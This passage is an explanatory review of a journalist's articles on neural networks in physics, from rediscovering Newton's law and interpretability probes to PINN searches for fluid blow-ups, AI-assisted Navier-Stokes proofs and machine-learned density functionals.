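where *v* is the variance of the true signal, *k* is the number of constants in the true equation, and Δ is how much longer that equation is to write down than the trivial one. Take *v* = 1, *k* = 2 and Δ = 5. The bound is then about 2.6 for 100 points and 7.7 for 1,000, so ten times as much data lets you tolerate roughly three times as much noise.

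Wood adds that where this program fails, no other scientist, human or machine, can succeed, but that is true only for scientists who have just the data. A physicist who knows from other experiments that the law must obey some symmetry can rule out many of the competing equations.

### Newton's law from a network

Distillation combines the two approaches. Researchers train a network on a task, then use symbolic regression to find an equation for what one part of the network does. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) describes an early version, in which one part of the network was designed to act as a force and another to add up the forces. Wood reports that the method later produced a formula for the density of dark matter clouds that was better than the existing human-designed one. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) also describes this formula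 as new.

His more striking example is the solar system. After receiving 30 years of positions, he writes, the algorithm "skipped Kepler's laws altogether, directly inferring Newton's law of gravitation", along with the masses of the planets and moons. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did get this result, but they had built a good deal of Newton's physics into the network:

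- **Second law.** The network divides the total force on each body by an adjustable number, which therefore acts as its mass.
- **Third law.** It calculates one force for each pair of bodies and applies the exact opposite to the other body.
- **Symmetry.** It sees only the displacements between bodies, so absolute position cannot matter. Random rotations during training teach it that direction in space doesn't matter either.

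The team also used spherical coordinates and logarithms to make learning easier. The remaining unknown was how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. PySR tested more than a hundred million equations, and the best was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Lemos and colleagues say the result was possible only because of the built-in assumptions, and Wood should have told his readers so. The data also partly relied on Newton's law, because NASA's Horizons service calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations.

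The experiment is still impressive, because the network had to work out the masses of 30 planets and moons, relative to the Sun's, at the same time as the force. Its mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average, and the error fell to 1.6% when the team replaced the network's force with the equation and fitted the masses again. The equation also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, as two videos in Wood's article show.

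An equation that outperforms the network is useful to physicists looking for a law, but it cannot be an exact description of the network. That is a problem if the goal is to find out what the network learned. Symbolic regression had kept the simple pattern and discarded the network's errors, which are part of what the network does.

### Good predictions without Newton

A network can predict orbits very well without having learned anything like Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn to do this quickly.

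When Vafa and colleagues ran PySR on the model's force predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. PySR found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues attribute the success of the earlier solar-system experiment to the laws of motion built into its network.

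In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that less specific assumptions can be enough. Vafa's transformer had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then looked for physical quantities in the network's internal activity with linear probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity off a network's units.

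With 100 past positions, the probes could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the force was almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Newtonian result is less surprising if you write out the calculation for a short time step Δ*t*:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

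The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so only the acceleration is left to work out, and in this simulation it amounts to the force. The network in Wood's article "skipped" Kepler because it was designed to process only one moment at a time, so it could not fit an ellipse to an orbit.

### Are equations easier to understand?

Wood contrasts the "opaque mechanisms" of neural networks with equations that people can read. In his opening example, the machine scientist found that a cell's division depends on its size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. In his view, the equation helped researchers understand why cells divide, while a neural network could have predicted only when they would divide.

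The single-galaxy problem offers a direct test, because Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmology with one galaxy*, have since applied PySR to it. For IllustrisTNG galaxies, their formula for the density of matter is:

Ω = ln[σ(*x*) + 0.62] − 0.0024/*R*

Here *R* measures how compact the stars are, and *x* combines their mass, their content of heavy elements and the speeds inside the galaxy. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts *x* to a value between 0 and 1. The typical error is 0.056, larger than the network's 0.034, although the tests were not identical.

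Since *x* is always positive, σ(*x*) lies between 0.5 and 1, which limits the first term to between about 0.11 and 0.48. The simulated universes had values from 0.1 to 0.5. Liao and colleagues interpret this restriction as a physical limit on how galaxies build up heavy elements, but the formula may just reflect the range of its training data. A reader can work out the term's range from the formula with a calculator, but would need experiments to find the same limit in a network.

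But the formula doesn't solve the problem of recipes. Liao and colleagues had to refit its three constants for each recipe, and it still did noticeably worse on two of the four. Refitting uses the true density, which is what astronomers would want to find with the formula. They also fitted it to the galaxies, not to Ding's network, so it doesn't show what that network calculates. Wood's contrast is sound if "readable" means easy to check, though the nonsense laws of gravity were readable too.

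### Looking inside language models

Wood has not reported on the large field of research into the insides of language models. Nobody designed a part of these models to be "the force", so there is no obvious place to fit an equation. Researchers instead record the activity of the model's units as the model processes text. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature. A circuit is a group of features that influence one another on the way to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for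 Texas were active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This kind of experiment changes the finished model directly, while the galaxy team had to retrain a substitute with fewer inputs. However, Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using probes have to know what to look for. Vafa and colleagues add that researchers may be able to read several different descriptions of a situation from a model's activity, and a probe cannot show which of them the model uses. Even a correct account of how a model handles one prompt may not predict what it will do with an unfamiliar one.

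## What has he reported about building physics into neural networks?

Wood's most recent article on neural networks, *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (January 2026), is about networks that, unlike those in the galaxy and solar-system studies, need no data because researchers train them on an equation.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids with viscosity, or internal friction, and the simpler Euler equations leave viscosity out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow under the Navier-Stokes equations always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, also called a blow-up, in which some quantity such as speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

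### Why an unstable blow-up is hard to find

The equation *u*′ = *u*², where *u*′ is the rate at which *u* changes, blows up in a simple way. The larger *u* gets, the faster it grows. Starting from *u* = 1, the solution is *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. A computer that follows *u* forward in time can never reach that point. But if you multiply *u* by (1 − *t*), you get 1 at every moment, which a computer can easily handle.

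Wood explains the same trick for fluids as zooming in on a steepening curve at exactly the rate that makes it stand still. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, the paper behind his article, write a quantity φ that blows up at *t* = 1 as:

φ(*x*, *t*) = (1 − *t*)ᵏ Φ(*y*), with *y* = *x* / (1 − *t*)^(1 + λ)

Φ is the frozen curve, λ sets the zoom rate, and *k* depends on λ. Only certain values of λ give a perfectly smooth curve. In Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a steepening wave, the frozen curves satisfy *y* = −Φ − *C*Φ^(1 + 1/λ) for some constant *C*. With λ = 1/2 the last power is 3 and the curve is smooth, but with λ = 0.45 the power is about 3.22 and it isn't. The search therefore has to find Φ and λ together.

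An unstable blow-up happens only under perfect starting conditions, while a stable one still happens if you change them a little. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University compared simulating an unstable blow-up to balancing a pen on its tip. A small tilt grows roughly like *e*ᵗ, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶, typical for a computer, reaches size 1 by about *t* = 37. Halving the error delays the fall by only 0.7. But if you look for the balanced position directly, you only have to find where the forces cancel. Buckmaster told Wood, "There's no time, so you don't care that it's unstable."

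### Training on an equation

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, is a network that researchers train to satisfy a known equation. Wood correctly says that it "adjusts itself until it can represent a function that solves that equation", but he doesn't explain that training reduces how much the network's answer violates the equation.

Take *u*′ = −*u* with *u*(0) = 1, and try *u* = 1 − *t* + *bt*². Here *b* is the only adjustable number, so it plays the part of the weights. An exact solution would make *u*′ + *u* zero everywhere, but this trial gives:

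*u*′ + *u* = (2*b* − 1)*t* + *bt*²

When *b* = 0, the violations at *t* = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, −0.5 and −1, and the mean of their squares is about 0.417. With *b* = 0.5, the mean falls to about 0.089. The best value, *b* ≈ 0.343, lowers it to 0.002, and finding that value requires no examples of the right answer.

The trial also has *u*(0) = 1 for every *b*. Without that condition, training could settle on *u* = 0, which satisfies the equation exactly but is useless. To rule out such useless answers, Wang and colleagues built symmetries and other known features of the frozen curve into their networks, including how it must fade at great distances. When early runs showed that some solutions vanished near the origin faster than expected, they built in that behavior too.

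Their networks are tiny, with a few thousand to tens of thousands of weights, so they could use Gauss-Newton, a training method that accounts for how the weights act in combination but would require too much computation for most networks. For one solution, it cut the largest violation to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on a single graphics chip. A second network, trained to correct the first one's errors, reduced the violation by another five orders of magnitude.

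### What the team found

| Equations | What they describe | Solutions | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) | A one-dimensional model of a fluid | One stable, two unstable | About 10⁻¹³ for the stable and first unstable, 10⁻⁷ for the second |
| Incompressible porous media | Fluid seeping through soil or rock | One stable, three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq, with a boundary | A close stand-in for Euler flow in a can | One stable, three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

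Wood reports four new unstable candidates for the can, but Wang and colleagues mark the fourth as unvalidated because they could not determine its λ reliably. Wood also writes that the group has become "about a billion times more accurate" since its first attempts. For the can, the violation fell from about 10⁻³ to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, an improvement of ten thousand to a hundred thousand times. Only the CCF results come near a billionfold improvement.

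Wood also says that the CCF equations describe fluids with a property akin to viscosity. In the paper, this property is an optional damping term of order α, and the team infers from λ how high α can go before the damping prevents the blow-up. The new candidate raises that limit from about 0.62 to 0.68. Ordinary viscosity corresponds to α = 2, so the model is further from Navier-Stokes than Wood's readers would suppose.

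Wood makes clear that none of the new candidates has a proof, but he doesn't explain why such a small violation isn't enough. For example, *x* = 0 violates the equation *x*² + 10⁻⁸ = 0 by only 10⁻⁸, yet no real number solves it. A proof has to put guaranteed limits on the error everywhere, including the computer's rounding, and then show that an exact solution lies close by. Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen did this in 2022 for the stable blow-up in a can, nearly a decade after Hou and Guo Luo had found it in a simulation. Wang and colleagues consider 10⁻¹³ accurate enough for a proof in the CCF case, but they warn that the required accuracy varies by problem.

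### The Navier-Stokes proofs

Wood's article treats simpler fluids as a way to approach Navier-Stokes. A month after it appeared, three mathematicians showed that practically no Euler blow-up that is symmetric about an axis persists once friction is added back, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (2026). This is a serious obstacle to the approach, because the DeepMind team's fluid in a can has that symmetry. Vlad Vicol, one of the three, still thought the team might find a blow-up for an Euler fluid without a boundary.

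The first Navier-Stokes proof came from AI agents running on a language model, which has little in common with a PINN. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found a blow-up after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

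A theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that, for any viscosity above zero, a suitable smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by *t* = 1 while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The blow-up is a shrinking vortex. When the time remaining falls by a factor of 100, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks about tenfold and its highest speeds rise slightly more than tenfold.

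The force is the unusual part. A flow put into the equations will generally leave something over, but the equations hold if that leftover is treated as an outside force. Training a PINN is meant to reduce this leftover to zero, whereas OpenAI's proof only has to keep it smooth. That is still hard, because the vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring around its core. The proof adds small oscillating pulses in the ring, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part.

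In January, Wood had introduced readers to the mathematicians behind this approach, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, describing them as rivals of the DeepMind team who worked with pencil and paper. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more extreme but requires very little extra force. Then they repeat this at finer and finer scales. Quanta Magazine credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind both OpenAI's proof and a set of results that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released some 12 hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't mention the pair in its section on previous work.

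The proof settles the prize question as the Clay Institute worded it, since one option in the official statement allows an outside force. Most specialists had wanted a blow-up without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that three mathematicians have proved that OpenAI's method can never be extended to the case without an outside force.

Also in September, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar used a PINN to find a candidate for an Euler blow-up with neither a boundary nor a force (*Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing*, on the blog Anima on AI, 2026). They had to steer the network away from trivial solutions. Their candidate appears to be stable, although Wood had reported a widespread belief that blow-ups in realistic fluids would be unstable. Tao (2026) called the candidate promising but noted that no one had yet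 rigorously demonstrated its stability, which might take an enormous effort.

Two months later, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the unforced Euler equations blow up in three dimensions, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for Navier-Stokes. Both proofs relied heavily on AI. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, for Navier-Stokes, they computed an approximate solution whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists nearby. This is the plan Wood had described in January, of finding a precise candidate and then proving it. Tao does not indicate that a PINN supplied the candidate.

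The numerical step matters as much here as it did for the fluid in a can. The Lean proof assumes that one particular computed solution exists, and the team had not yet released that solution when Faisal (2026) wrote about it the next day in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*.

### A formula for electrons

In *Quantum Complexity Tamed by Machine Learning* (February 2022), Wood wrote about density functional theory, the standard method for calculating how electrons behave in molecules and materials. Tracking every electron separately takes too much computing, but in 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electrons' overall density, or how thickly they are spread at each point, contains all the necessary information.

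A functional is a rule that turns a whole function into a single number. Here it turns the density *n* into an energy, and the electrons settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy. Wood calls the density a juice, a soup and a stew but never defines "functional", the word most likely to confuse readers.

Nobody knows the exact functional. Physicists calculate most of the energy by known rules and put the remaining quantum effects into a term called exchange and correlation, which they have to approximate. The simplest version of the exchange part, in the units that physicists use for atoms, is:

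*E* ≈ −0.74 ∫ *n*^(4/3) d*r*

This approximation uses only the density at each point. Wood describes better approximations as higher rungs on a ladder. The next rung adds how quickly the density changes from place to place. SCAN, a leading functional from 2015 that John Perdew's group designed by hand, satisfies all 17 mathematical rules known for the third rung. A network that Sebastian Dick and Marivi Fernández-Serra trained for the same rung beat SCAN by only about 10% on unfamiliar molecules.

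DeepMind's functional, DM21, is on the fourth rung. Chemists had long calculated one part of the energy as a fixed mixture of two methods, 80% of one and 20% of the other. DeepMind's network varies the mixture from point to point. Wood writes that the team worried less about physical principles and relied instead on data from thousands of molecules whose energies were already known and hundreds more whose energies it calculated on supercomputers.

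The training data also included imaginary systems with a fraction of an electron, or with an electron's spin split between up and down. No experiment could supply these examples, but theory determines their energies, so the team used them to teach the network physical principles through data.

The fractions matter when a molecule breaks apart. Suppose two distant protons share one electron. A hydrogen atom has an energy of −13.6 electronvolts, so half an electron on each proton should contribute −6.8, for the same total as a whole electron on one of them. If a functional gives −8 for each half, the total is −16, and the calculation wrongly favours spreading the electron out. Many standard functionals make this kind of error. They also make a related error with spin, which gives too high an energy for a hydrogen molecule whose atoms are far apart. Wood describes both problems and reports that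 DM21 places electrons more accurately and handles their spins better. He doesn't mention the fractional systems that the team used to correct these errors.

He passes on a warning from the chemist Kieron Burke that promising functionals often turn out to have fatal flaws, and he points out that DM21 was trained only on elements from the first three rows of the periodic table. This caution proved justified when chemists tried DM21 on transition metals. Its accuracy was respectable, but the calculations often failed to converge on an answer. Data has continued to help. In 2025 Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a functional trained on a much larger collection of precise calculations. Its typical error for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms was about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for useful predictions in chemistry.

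Perdew told Wood that he would probably not spend much time on machine learning because machines "can't yet explain to us what they have learned". DM21 calculates an energy, but Perdew wants a principle he can use in the next functional.

### The shape of extra dimensions

In an April 2024 article on string theory, Wood describes a calculation much like a PINN's. The theory requires extra dimensions too small to see, and their shape determines which particles exist and how heavy they are. To work out the masses, physicists need the shape's metric, the rule that gives the distance between neighbouring points. They have no formula for the metric of the shapes that interest them, and older numerical methods are slow, so they train networks to approximate the metric that satisfies the required equation. Wood reports that theorists can now calculate a set of particles from a shape, though not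 yet the particles of our universe.

### Using a network is not the same as explaining it

The physicists in these articles are mostly using neural networks, not working out why they succeed. They use DM21 to get an energy and the single-galaxy network to get a density of matter. In a PINN, physics also limits which answers the network can give, as Newton's second and third laws did in the solar-system network.

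A theory of neural networks would have to explain, for instance, why a network with far more weights than training examples can still label new photographs correctly. The success of PINNs doesn't help much with that, because you can test a PINN's answer anywhere by putting it into the equation, but there is no equation for whether a photograph shows a cat.

Wood has covered neural networks as tools and physics as a constraint on them, and his fluid article is about both. None of his seven articles is about the theory of why training finds weights that work. The closest in subject is his report on physical neural networks, which describes getting a metal plate to read digits.
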